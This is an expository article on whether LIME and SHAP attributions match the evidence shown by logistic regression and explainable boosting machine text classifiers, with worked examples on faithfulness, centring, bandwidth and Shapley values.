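# Do LIME and SHAP recover the same evidence as interpretable sparse text models?

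## What "the same evidence" can mean

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as positive or negative, to a piece of text. Two classifiers both label the five-word film review "entirely predictable and lacks energy" negative. One adds up weights for individual words, and anyone can look up how much each word counted. The other is a neural network with about a hundred million learned numbers, and looking at those numbers does not reveal which words mattered.

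A post-hoc explainer estimates which inputs drove a finished model's output, without looking inside the model. Two well-known examples are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017). Both run the model on versions of the text with some words missing, record how the output changes, and use the changes to give each word a score, called its attribution. Whether these scores point to the same evidence as the sparse model's weights depends on what is being compared, and people easily confuse several different comparisons.

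### Two ways to reach a label

Both classifiers learn from a training set, here a collection of reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, describe the additive kind, which turns each text into a list of features and learns one weight per feature. A positive weight counts as evidence for the class, and a negative weight counts as evidence against it. To classify a new text, the program multiplies each feature's value by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the intercept.

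Text features are usually n-grams, sequences of n adjacent words. The review above contains five unigrams (single words) and four bigrams, including "lacks energy". A sparse text model is a classifier whose score is a sum of visible terms over a limited set of n-grams, so a phrase that rarely occurs in the training set may get no term. "Predictable" will probably have one, but "lacks energy" may well not. Logistic regression is a sparse text model that gives each n-gram a fixed weight. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is another, which can also fit a curved effect for each n-gram and add terms for pairs of n-grams.

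The sum can be any number because it is a log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability that the review is positive. A log-odds of 0 means 50%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For example, a logistic regression over single words might have a weight of −1.5 for "predictable", −1.1 for "lacks", +0.4 for "energy", +0.2 for "entirely" and 0 for "and", with an intercept of +0.1. (All figures for this review are invented for illustration.) The sum is −1.9, which corresponds to a 13% probability of a positive review. Each word's number is its contribution, the exact amount it adds to the log-odds of this document, and the prediction depends only on these contributions and the intercept.

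A transformer classifier has no such list. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the same five words as its example of sentiment classification and describes the steps for BERT, a widely used transformer. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then recompute these vectors, and in every layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from all the other tokens on both sides. By the end, "energy" after "lacks" has a different vector from "energy" after "full of". A special marker at the start of the text passes through the same layers, and its final vector represents the whole review. A small classifier on top turns that vector into a label. Fine-tuning trains this classifier on labelled reviews and usually also changes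 the network beneath it slightly.

The top part of a BERT classifier can be a logistic regression, so the classifier may also end in a weighted sum. But that sum runs over 768 numbers that do not correspond to words, and each number depends on the entire text. The transformer therefore has no separate weight for a word like "energy", which has one weight in the sparse model regardless of the words around it.

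Explanations can also be local, concerning one prediction, or global, ranking features over a whole dataset or model. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar (2025) classes LIME and Shapley values, which SHAP computes, as local methods, though one can combine SHAP scores from many texts into a global ranking. In logistic regression, the weight of "predictable" is global because it is the same for every review, but the word's contribution to a prediction is local because it is zero in any review without the word. Local and global explanations can rank words differently. If "excruciating" has a weight of −3 but occurs in one review in a thousand, and "bad" has a weight of −0.8 and occurs in one in ten, then "excruciating" dominates the few reviews that contain it, but "bad" has a much larger average effect over the corpus, 0.08 against 0.003.

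### Three questions about one review

Suppose the transformer gives the review a 5% probability of being positive, and someone runs SHAP on that prediction. They also count how often each word appears in positive and negative reviews in the training set, where half the reviews are positive.

| Word | Contribution in the logistic regression | SHAP attribution for the transformer | Positive share of training reviews with the word |
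|---|---|---|---|
| entirely | +0.2 | −0.1 | 50% |
| predictable | −1.5 | −0.5 | 22% |
| and | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| lacks | −1.1 | −1.7 | 27% |
| energy | +0.4 | −0.8 | 61% |

At least three questions about "the same evidence" arise from these columns:

1. Does the explainer return the known terms of a sparse model when someone applies it to that model?
2. Do attributions for a transformer match the terms of a separately trained sparse model?
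3. Does either list show the words that carry information about the label in the data?

A recovery test checks an explainer against a model's known terms. Here, one would run LIME or SHAP on the logistic regression as if its weights were unknown, then compare the scores with the contributions in the table. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on hospital notes in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*. They trained a logistic regression and an EBM, among other models, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They then compared the output of LIME and SHAP with the "true local explanations", which they read directly from the two models.

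Even with an answer key, a correct explanation need not match it number for number. SHAP measures a word's effect relative to its average effect, so, as Molnar points out, the Shapley values of a linear model are its terms minus their averages. If "predictable" occurs in 4% of reviews, its average contribution is −0.06, and an accurate SHAP score for this review is −1.44 instead of −1.5. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the broader point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on choices of this sort, including the baseline, which is the reference input or average against which the method measures a feature's effect. A recovery test has to account for the baseline, or a correct explainer will appear to fail.

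Comparing attributions for a transformer with the terms of a separate sparse model is a cross-model comparison, which has no known correct answer to check against. Even if SHAP has passed the recovery test on the logistic regression and its scores for the transformer are accurate, the lists in the table still differ. "Predictable" has the largest contribution in the logistic regression but only the third-largest attribution for the transformer, which relies mostly on "lacks" and "energy". "Energy" also changes sign. The logistic regression gives it +0.4 because reviewers who mention energy mostly mean it as praise, and a sum of single-word contributions cannot capture this reviewer's complaint that energy is missing. The transformer can combine the two words. Both lists are correct because they describe different models, which reached the same label from different words.

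A mismatch in a real comparison is harder to interpret because we can't assume the explainer was accurate. The explainer may be wrong, the classifiers may really differ, or both. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, distinguish these possibilities by using "model" for the classifier and "method" for the procedure that scores its words. They trained several models on the same reviews, from linear classifiers to BERT, and applied several methods to each. This design makes it possible to change the model while holding the method fixed, or the reverse, whereas comparing SHAP scores for BERT with logistic regression weights changes both at once.

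Two equally accurate models may still produce different lists of words. If "predictable" and "formulaic" tend to occur in the same reviews, one model may put its weight on the first word and the other on the second. Molnar uses the established name for this, the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film that tells four incompatible versions of a murder.

Whether a word carries information about the label is a question about the reviews, and one can answer it by counting, without any classifier. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a test for it. Let n be the number of texts that contain the word, p̂ the share of them with a given label, and p₀ the share one would expect if the word had nothing to do with the label. Then

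z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

measures how far the word departs from chance. If 78 of 100 reviews with "predictable" are negative, z is 5.6, which is strong evidence of an association. If 7 of 9 are, the share is almost the same but z is only 1.7, and that counts for little when one tests thousands of words at a time.

By this count, "entirely" has no association with the label, but the logistic regression gives it a weight of +0.2. This can happen in a good model. Suppose "entirely" often comes before "predictable" in negative reviews, but is otherwise more common in positive ones ("entirely charming"). The two tendencies cancel out in the raw count. But the regression has a separate term for "predictable" that accounts for the negative association, so the weight left for "entirely" is positive.

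*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simple example. Let a feature X₁ equal Y − X₂, where Y is the label and X₂ is a nuisance quantity independent of it. The best linear model is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y exactly. X₂ gets the same weight as X₁, although on its own it is useless for predicting the label. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. An explainer that returned both weights would pass the recovery test perfectly and still list a feature with no statistical link to the label. The problem comes from reading the weights as facts about the data, so it affects sparse models just as much as post-hoc explainers.

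A word can also carry plenty of information and have no term in the model, like "formulaic" in a model that kept only "predictable". In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show that whether SHAP credits such a feature depends on the version used. They built a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One version of SHAP gives body mass index a score of zero, since changing it cannot change the output. Another version uses the known features to estimate the unknown ones, and it gives body mass index some credit because it correlates with the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues think both versions are useful. Someone refused a loan needs the first, which shows what the bank's model used, while the second suits a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response,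 who cares little about any one model.

The value of a counted association is open to argument. Gardner and colleagues discuss the word "amazing", which occurs more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones. They call all such single-word associations spurious in language understanding problems, because a competent reader would judge a review by its whole context, including any negation or sarcasm. That is a demanding standard, and they accept that the association is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately. The question about the data is only whether the association exists, not whether a classifier should depend on it.

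### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing but wrong about the model. In the table, "lacks" has more than three times the attribution of "predictable", and "energy" also ranks above "predictable". A reader who hadn't seen the table would probably still believe that the transformer labelled the review negative mainly because of "predictable" and much less because of "lacks", since both words are obvious reasons to call a review negative.

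Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relies on. A list of sensible words is almost always plausible, but someone could produce it from a dictionary of negative words without running the transformer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even an objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion for different reasons.

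The reverse also occurs. The logistic regression added 0.4 to its score for "energy", which looks like a mistake because the reviewer is complaining about a lack of it. An explanation that left out this contribution to avoid confusing the reader would be less faithful to the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often score plausibility by how closely an explanation resembles the words that human annotators highlighted. A high score shows only agreement with the annotators. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and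 random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and they would do better at their task, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. The danger is greatest where the explanation has legal weight. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and mistakes a persuasive but unfaithful explanation for the model's real grounds.

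They are equally wary of the label "inherently interpretable", which they treat as a claim that needs checking. For the logistic regression, we can check it by adding the contributions and the intercept, which gives −1.9. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, offer a criterion that fits this case. The interpretable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Changing the weight of "predictable" from −1.5 to −0.5 raises the log-odds to −0.9. The list of contributions is therefore faithful to the logistic regression, but this doesn't guarantee that it explains the transformer's label.

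The transformer has no word weights to add up, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. Each test makes its own assumptions, and the tests do not always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

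## What logistic regression and explainable boosting machines show as evidence

A sparse text model can serve as a reference for checking LIME and SHAP because its prediction is a sum whose terms are all visible. Those terms depend on how the text was converted to numbers and how the weights were learned, so two sparse models trained on the same reviews can show different evidence.

### From text to numbers

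The simplest features are counts. A program splits each text into words, collects a vocabulary of n-grams from the training set, and records how often each n-gram occurs in each text. This gives a table with one row per text and one column per n-gram. According to *Feature extraction*, part of the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, typically more than 99% of the entries are zeros. Its example is a set of 10,000 short texts, such as emails, which might use about 100,000 different words in total but only 100 to 1,000 each. A word that never occurred in training has no column, so the model ignores it.

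Counts of single words discard word order, so "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" produce identical rows. Adding bigrams separates them, since "is this" occurs only in the question. A programmer can also replace the counts with 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent".

Raw counts are largest for words like "the", which say little about the content of a text. TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, corrects for this by giving more weight to rarer terms. In scikit-learn's default version, the value of term t in text d is

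tf(t, d) × [ln((1 + n)/(1 + df(t))) + 1],

where tf(t, d) is the count, n is the number of texts and df(t) is the number of texts that contain the term. The program then divides each row by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values, so that long texts do not get larger numbers just for being long.

Scikit-learn's worked example has six texts. The first contains one term three times and another once. The more frequent term occurs in all six texts, so its value is 3 × 1 = 3. The rarer one occurs in two, so its value is 1 × 1.85 = 1.85. Dividing these values by the row's length, 3.52, gives 0.85 and 0.52.

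The division complicates any explanation that works by deleting words. Deleting the rarer term from this text raises the value of the frequent term from 0.85 to 1, although the frequent term's count has not changed. If both terms have a weight of 1, the deleted term contributed 0.52 to the score, but the score falls by only 0.38. An explainer that deletes words from the raw text could measure that drop accurately and still produce a result that differs from the model's own list.

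### Weights and contributions

Logistic regression computes the log-odds s of a text from its feature values x_j:

s = b + Σ w_j x_j, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)),

where b is the intercept, p is the probability of the positive class and w_j is the weight of n-gram j, which contributes w_j x_j.

Training looks for weights that give the correct labels high probabilities. With thousands of n-grams, a model can fit the training set almost perfectly by putting large weights on rare phrases that happen to occur in one class only, and these weights are useless for new texts. Programmers therefore add a penalty for large weights. Training then minimises

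Σ −ln(pᵢ) + λ Σ |w_j| with an L1 penalty, or
Σ −ln(pᵢ) + λ Σ w_j² with an L2 penalty,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of text i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. L2 is the default in scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*.

L1 and L2 penalties leave very different lists of n-grams. L1 adds λ to the penalty for each unit of weight, even when the weight is small, so an n-gram that improves the fit by less than λ per unit gets a weight of exactly zero. The L2 penalty on a small weight is close to zero, so weak n-grams keep small weights. A scikit-learn example separates images of the digits 0–4 from images of 5–9. With a strong penalty, L1 set 84% of the weights to zero and reached 86% accuracy, while L2 set only 5% to zero and reached 89%. The example uses pixels rather than words, but with text too, a shorter list may reduce accuracy.

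Suppose a model has an intercept of 0 and invented weights of −0.4 for "not", +1.2 for "good" and −2.0 for the bigram "not good". If a review contains only the words "not good", all three presence features equal 1, so their contributions equal their weights. The contributions add up to −1.2, which corresponds to a 23% probability that the review is positive.

This account is exact, but its entries are n-grams, and "good" appears in two of them. The term for "good" alone is positive, but the two terms add up to −0.8. Whether "good" counts for or against this review therefore depends on how the bigram's weight is assigned. The model can make its prediction without dividing that weight between words, but an explainer that reports one score per word has to divide it. SHAP, for instance, splits the −2.0 equally between the two words.

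### How an explainable boosting machine works

A fixed weight forces a feature's effect to be a straight line: twice the value, twice the contribution. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, introduced the explainable boosting machine to relax this. InterpretML is Microsoft's open-source package for interpretable models, and it contains the standard EBM program. For classification, the EBM's log-odds are

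s = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k),

where β₀ is the intercept, each f_j is a function of one feature, and the optional terms f_jk cover pairs of features. Each function works as a lookup table. The program divides the range of a feature into bins and stores one number per bin. To classify a text, it looks up one number for every term and adds them to the intercept, as InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes.

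Training fills in these tables by boosting, which corrects the remaining errors in many small steps. The program fits a very small decision tree to the current errors, using only the first feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's table. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, then starts again. This fraction, the learning rate, is so small that the order of the features hardly matters. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) report in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* that the final tables are averages over several EBMs, each trained on a different subsample of the data.

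According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the package stopped using strict rotation by default in February 2024 and now mixes in "greedy" steps, which update the function for whichever feature currently helps most. This can improve accuracy but may also change the learned functions, so two EBMs from different versions of the package can give different explanations of the same data.

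Caruana (2020), one of the EBM's developers, describes how the model adds pair terms. It first fits the single-feature terms and freezes them. It then ranks the possible pairs by how well they match the remaining errors, and boosts as many of the top pairs as the user wants. With text, there are many pairs to rank, since 10,000 n-grams form about 50 million.

A plot of f_j against the feature's value is called a shape function. Suppose an EBM uses the TF-IDF value of "good", and the shape function is −0.1 where the word is absent, +0.5 for values up to 0.2, and +0.6 above that. The height of the curve is the evidence the feature contributes, so a review with a value of 0.3 gets +0.6. The curve is nearly flat once the word is present, so repeating "good" adds little evidence. A logistic regression cannot represent that pattern with one weight. Naylor and colleagues plotted a shape function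 for the stem "intub" in their hospital notes.

With presence features there is no curve left to plot. The table for an n-gram has just two entries, f_j(0) and f_j(1), and

f_j(x_j) = f_j(0) + [f_j(1) − f_j(0)] x_j.

The first part is a constant that can be added to the intercept, and the second is a weight times a feature value. An EBM over 0/1 features without pair terms therefore has the form of a logistic regression with w_j = f_j(1) − f_j(0), so either model can make any prediction the other can. They can still learn different weights, because logistic regression penalizes large weights, while the EBM takes small steps and stops when its predictions on held-out texts no longer improve.

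With pair terms, an EBM over single words can learn that "not" and "good" together count against a film. In the two-word review, the pair term works just like the bigram. In longer texts it differs because it also applies when the words are not next to each other, as in "a good cast and not too long".

InterpretML's *Group Importances* explains a model globally by averaging each term's absolute contribution over the training set. The package also offers the difference between the highest and lowest entries in a term's table, which measures the largest effect the term can have, even if that effect is rare. In InterpretML's example model of diabetes progression, the patient's sex ranks fourth in importance by the average and seventh by the difference. The two rankings can differ more for text, where a rare word such as "excruciating" can have a larger effect than a common word such as "bad"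 but a smaller average contribution.

### Raw and centred contributions

The contributions of a logistic regression are usually raw, w_j x_j, so an absent n-gram, which has a value of zero, contributes nothing. A centred contribution is w_j(x_j − x̄_j), where x̄_j is the feature's average value over the training set. The total does not change, because the subtracted averages are added to the starting value, which becomes b + Σ w_j x̄_j.

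The table shows both versions for the review "not good". The model here also has a term for "boring", a word that does not occur in the review, with a weight of −1.5.

| N-gram | Weight | Share of training reviews with it | Raw contribution | Centred contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.4 | 50% | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| good | +1.2 | 40% | +1.20 | +0.72 |
| not good | −2.0 | 5% | −2.00 | −1.90 |
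| boring | −1.5 | 10% | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Starting value | | | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Log-odds | | | −1.20 | −1.20 |

The absence of "boring" contributes +0.15 to the score of the review "not good", because the word lowers review scores by 0.15 on average but doesn't lower this one. Each such contribution is small, but there are many. In a model with 10,000 n-grams, a review that contains 150 of them has 9,850 centred contributions from absent n-grams.

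An EBM's tables are centred, meaning that each table's contributions average to zero over the training rows. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* trains a tiny model to predict a number on three rows, one with "Fiji" and two with "Peru". The learned table adds 84.55 for Fiji and subtracts 42.28 for Peru, and the intercept is the average of the three targets. An EBM and a logistic regression could therefore make identical predictions on every review and still give different contributions. Comparing them requires converting one list first, and the same applies to SHAP scores.

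Centring also affects global rankings. For a presence feature that occurs in a share q of the texts, the average absolute contribution is q|w| when raw and 2q(1 − q)|w| when centred. For example, if "film" occurs in 90% of reviews with a weight of +0.3 and "dull" occurs in 8% with a weight of −1.5, "film" ranks higher on raw contributions (0.27 against 0.12) but "dull" ranks higher on centred ones (0.22 against 0.05). The centred ranking is probably closer to what most readers expect, since a word that occurs in nearly every review does little to distinguish between them.

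### When n-grams share the weight

Individual weights are hard to interpret when the n-grams tend to occur together. This is unavoidable with bigrams, because every review that contains "not good" also contains "not" and "good".

The extreme case is a pair of words that always occur together, as "sci" and "fi" might if the program splits "sci-fi" at the hyphen. Any two weights that add up to 1, such as 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2, give the same predictions, so the data cannot determine which pair is right. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* rules out such exact overlaps when there is no penalty, because the fit would have no unique answer. An L2 penalty favours the equal split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². An L1 penalty is the same for 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5.

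When several n-grams are near-duplicates, L1 often keeps one and drops the others, so "formulaic" can end up without a term while "predictable" has one. scikit-learn's *Linear Models* mentions that L1-penalised linear regression can, under certain conditions, recover exactly the features whose true weights are non-zero. When those conditions fail, the usual reason is strong correlation between features, which is common among n-grams.

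EBMs tend to spread the weight across overlapping features instead, because training updates each feature in turn. One of InterpretML's examples predicts income from census records that contain education twice, as a category and as a number. These two features have importances of 0.11 and 0.43, both below marital status at 0.45. As a group, they score 0.51 and rank above marital status. The program calculates the group's importance by adding the features' contributions in each record before taking absolute values. One could do the same for families of n-grams like "predictable" and "so predictable", and the result should depend less on how training divided the weight.

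A change in training can also move weight between features without any visible loss of accuracy. Liyanage and Thayasivam searched for EBM settings, such as the learning rate and the number of bins, that would make the predicted incomes of men and women more alike. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature in the standard EBM, with a score of 0.44, to the tenth in the new one, with a score of 0.14. The AUROC, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, barely changed, from 0.929 to 0.928. The new model may have got some of the same information from other features, such as relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

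Both explanations were exact, so the Rashomon effect can occur even between two models of the same kind with the same features.

### Exact but hard to read

An EBM is not sparse by default. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble, 2023) notes that training cycles through all the features, so each gets at least one term and 300 features produce at least 300 terms. The default number of pair terms has also grown. In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell trained a standard EBM on 85 features of insurance customers, and the model had 162 terms, 77 of them pairs. At that rate, a vocabulary of 10,000 n-grams would add about 9,000 pairs. Each term's contribution would still be exact, but there would be too many terms for a person to read.

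Greenwell and colleagues propose a second training step. They treat each term's contribution as a new feature, fit an L1-penalised linear model to these features, and delete every term whose coefficient is zero. They do not allow negative coefficients because these would reverse a term's meaning. On data about patients with the nerve disease ALS, this step cut the EBM from 379 terms to 19 with little change in the error.

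Ten of the 19 terms on the short list are pairs, and all ten include the time since the disease began. That variable's own term is no longer on the list, so someone who scanned for single features would miss it. Charran (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, describes this as a general weakness of EBMs, in which one feature can dominate all the pairs and some pairs are spurious combinations with redundant features. A text EBM with pair terms could have the same problem with a common word like "not".

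Even a short, exact list describes only the model. One of InterpretML's maintainers says in a GitHub discussion that EBMs are not guaranteed to match the process that produced the data. The list is even weaker evidence about causes. The word "intubated" may well raise a model's estimate of a patient's risk of death because doctors intubate people who are already very ill, but that doesn't mean removing the tube would save them. Naylor and colleagues warn against reading any of their explanations as causal, including the exact ones.

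### What sparse models lose in accuracy

Transformers are usually more accurate than sparse models on text, though the gap can be modest. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers on 50,000 IMDb film reviews, half for training and half for testing. A logistic regression over 10,000 n-grams of one to three words labelled 88.9% of the test reviews correctly. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 92.6%, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, reached 93.0%. The real difference may be larger, because the transformers read only the first 128 tokens of each review and the logistic regression had no such limit.

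Longer n-grams capture part of what single words miss. They raised the n-gram models' accuracy by about four points, roughly the size of the remaining gap between logistic regression and RoBERTa. Special handling of negation also helped these models more than it helped the transformers. But no model in the comparison handled context reliably. Error rates were 16.8% on reviews with complex negation and 18.9% on sarcastic ones, against 7.9% on ordinary reviews. Phrases like "not without its advantage" were often classified as negative.

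The gap was similar for student feedback on courses, where *Outcome-Based Education* (2025) reports 96% accuracy for DistilBERT and 91% for logistic regression. Most of the classifiers, including logistic regression, handled simple sentences such as "It is satisfactory" well. A transformer also did best on the hospital notes of Naylor and colleagues, where the EBM did worse than logistic regression.

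That last result contrasts with results on tables of numbers, where EBMs often beat logistic regression. In Nori and colleagues' tests, the EBM was ahead on three of five datasets, with an AUROC of 0.851 against 0.804 for predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. Those tables contain quantities like age and income, for which a curve can fit better than a straight line. A curve has much less advantage with n-grams, and none with presence features.

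Large language models are not always more accurate than simpler classifiers. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) sorted public comments on where Germany should store its nuclear waste into 14 topics. They trained logistic regression and boosted trees on 189 comments, and gave models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 the task without any training examples. The language models were no more accurate than the trained classifiers, and sometimes less accurate. This result is weak evidence about how a transformer fine-tuned on the same comments would perform. Some of the trained classifiers also used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a neural network, so they were not sparse text models.

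On the IMDb reviews, logistic regression was wrong in 11.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 7.0%. The two models therefore gave different labels to at most 18.1% of the reviews, even if they never erred on the same one. On the rest, at least four reviews in five, they gave the same label, and any disagreement is about which words support it.

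## How LIME and SHAP assign a prediction to words

A transformer has no word contributions that can be read directly from the model, so attributing its prediction to words requires a separate calculation, usually LIME or SHAP. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, describe these as the two most widely adopted post-hoc methods. People also use them on sparse models. Zia and Malik, for example, applied both to logistic regressions that detect hate speech in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew.

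LIME and SHAP both fit a sum of word scores to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text. They differ in which copies they make and how they weight them. Each method also has settings that change the scores, sometimes enough to turn a word from evidence for a label into evidence against it.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to approximate any classifier in the neighbourhood of one text. The approximation is a linear model whose inputs record only whether each word is present, even if the classifier itself works with vectors that mean nothing to a reader. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the steps of the standard program. For a text with d distinct words, it does the following:

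1. Draw a number s from 1 to d, with every number equally likely.
2. Pick s of the distinct words at random and delete them. If "good" occurs ten times and is one of the words picked, all ten occurrences go.
3. Run the classifier on what remains and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Repeat this until there are 5,000 versions of the text.
5. Give each version a weight, which is smaller the more words are missing.
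6. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word. The method is weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty.
7. Show the words with the largest coefficients.

The weight of a version with s deleted words is

π = exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d).

D is the cosine distance between the full text and the shortened one, each represented as a row of ones and zeros for present and absent words. The bandwidth ν sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The program multiplies the distance by 100, so its default bandwidth of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25. At that setting, the weight is 0.98 for a version with a tenth of its words deleted, 0.50 with half deleted, and 0.02 with nine-tenths deleted. Only the number of deleted words matters, so deleting "the" from a review gives the same distance as deleting "not".

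LIME shows ten words by default, according to its documentation. For lists of more than six words, it fits a regression on all the words and keeps those with the largest coefficients. For shorter lists, it adds one word at a time. In both cases, it then refits the regression on only the chosen words, so asking for a shorter list can also change the scores of the words that stay on it.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned an association that was real in this data but would not hold for texts from elsewhere.

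### How the bandwidth can change a sign

Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's coefficient for the word "came" in one document against the bandwidth ν. The coefficient is negative when ν is about 0.1 and positive when ν is above 0.2, so changing only the bandwidth can switch the word from counting against the class to counting for it. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

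The "not good" model from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its weights were −0.4 for "not", +1.2 for "good" and −2.0 for the bigram "not good". Suppose a long review contains "not good" once, and all its other words have a weight of zero. "Good" raises the log-odds by 1.2 in a shortened version without "not", but lowers them by 0.8 in a version with "not". LIME's coefficient for "good" is an average of these two effects. With a narrow bandwidth, the average depends mostly on nearly complete versions of the review, and most of them still contain "not".

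The table gives the coefficients that follow from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas for a long text, if LIME explains the log-odds.

| Bandwidth ν | Weighted share of versions with "not" in the average for "good" | Coefficient of "not" | Coefficient of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 (default) | 63% | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| Very large | 50% | −1.4 | +0.2 |

All three rows describe the model correctly, but they average over different sets of altered reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can be so non-linear, even for texts close to the original, that no linear model describes it well. LIME therefore also returns R², which measures how well the linear model fits the classifier's outputs. A low value is a reason to distrust the coefficients.

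### How SHAP works

SHAP has no bandwidth. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the words are the members and the classifier's output is the amount to divide. Let v(S) be the output when only the words in the set S are present. In a text of M words, word i receives

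φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of words in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when word i joins the words in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly those words come before word i when the words arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a word's average effect on arrival, over all possible orders.

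The two words in the review "not good" can be added in only two orders. The model returns 0 for no words, −0.4 for "not" alone, +1.2 for "good" alone and −1.2 for both.

| Order of arrival | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| "good", then "not" | −2.4 | +1.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1.4 | +0.2 |

The Shapley values add up to −1.2, which is the output for the full review minus the output for no words. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Shapley values have it for every text and classifier, but LIME does not guarantee it.

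Local accuracy is one of three properties that Lundberg and Lee require. The other two are that a missing word gets a score of zero, and that a word's score does not fall if the model changes so that the word's effect grows or stays the same in every context. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy all three. But the proof takes v(S) as given, so it does not determine what text to give the classifier when some words are "missing", or on what scale to measure its output.

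One score per word cannot show an interaction. A purely additive model with weights of −1.4 and +0.2 would produce the same two scores, although it would rate "good" alone as only barely positive. The Python library ELI5 has a variant of LIME whose linear model includes bigrams by default. With weights of −0.4, +1.2 and −2.0, such a model can reproduce all four outputs for this review exactly. ELI5 can also give the same word different scores at different positions, but according to its documentation, this makes the results noisier and may require more samples.

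### Calculating SHAP scores for longer texts

A text of M tokens has 2^M subsets. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) calculated exact Shapley values for a BERT sentiment classifier, but only for texts of at most 15 tokens, which have up to 32,768 subsets. A text of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰, so the standard programs approximate Shapley values.

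KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own approximation, is a regression like LIME's with different weights. A version that keeps k of the M words gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of M. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty text, so the fitted sum has to match the classifier exactly on both. In the two-word review, the scores must add up to −1.2 and otherwise stay as close as possible to −0.4 and +1.2, the outputs for each word alone. Those two outputs add up to 0.8, which is 2.0 too high. Both have the same weight, so each score drops by 1.0, to −1.4 and +0.2. This regression gives exact Shapley values if it includes every subset, and estimates if it uses a sample.

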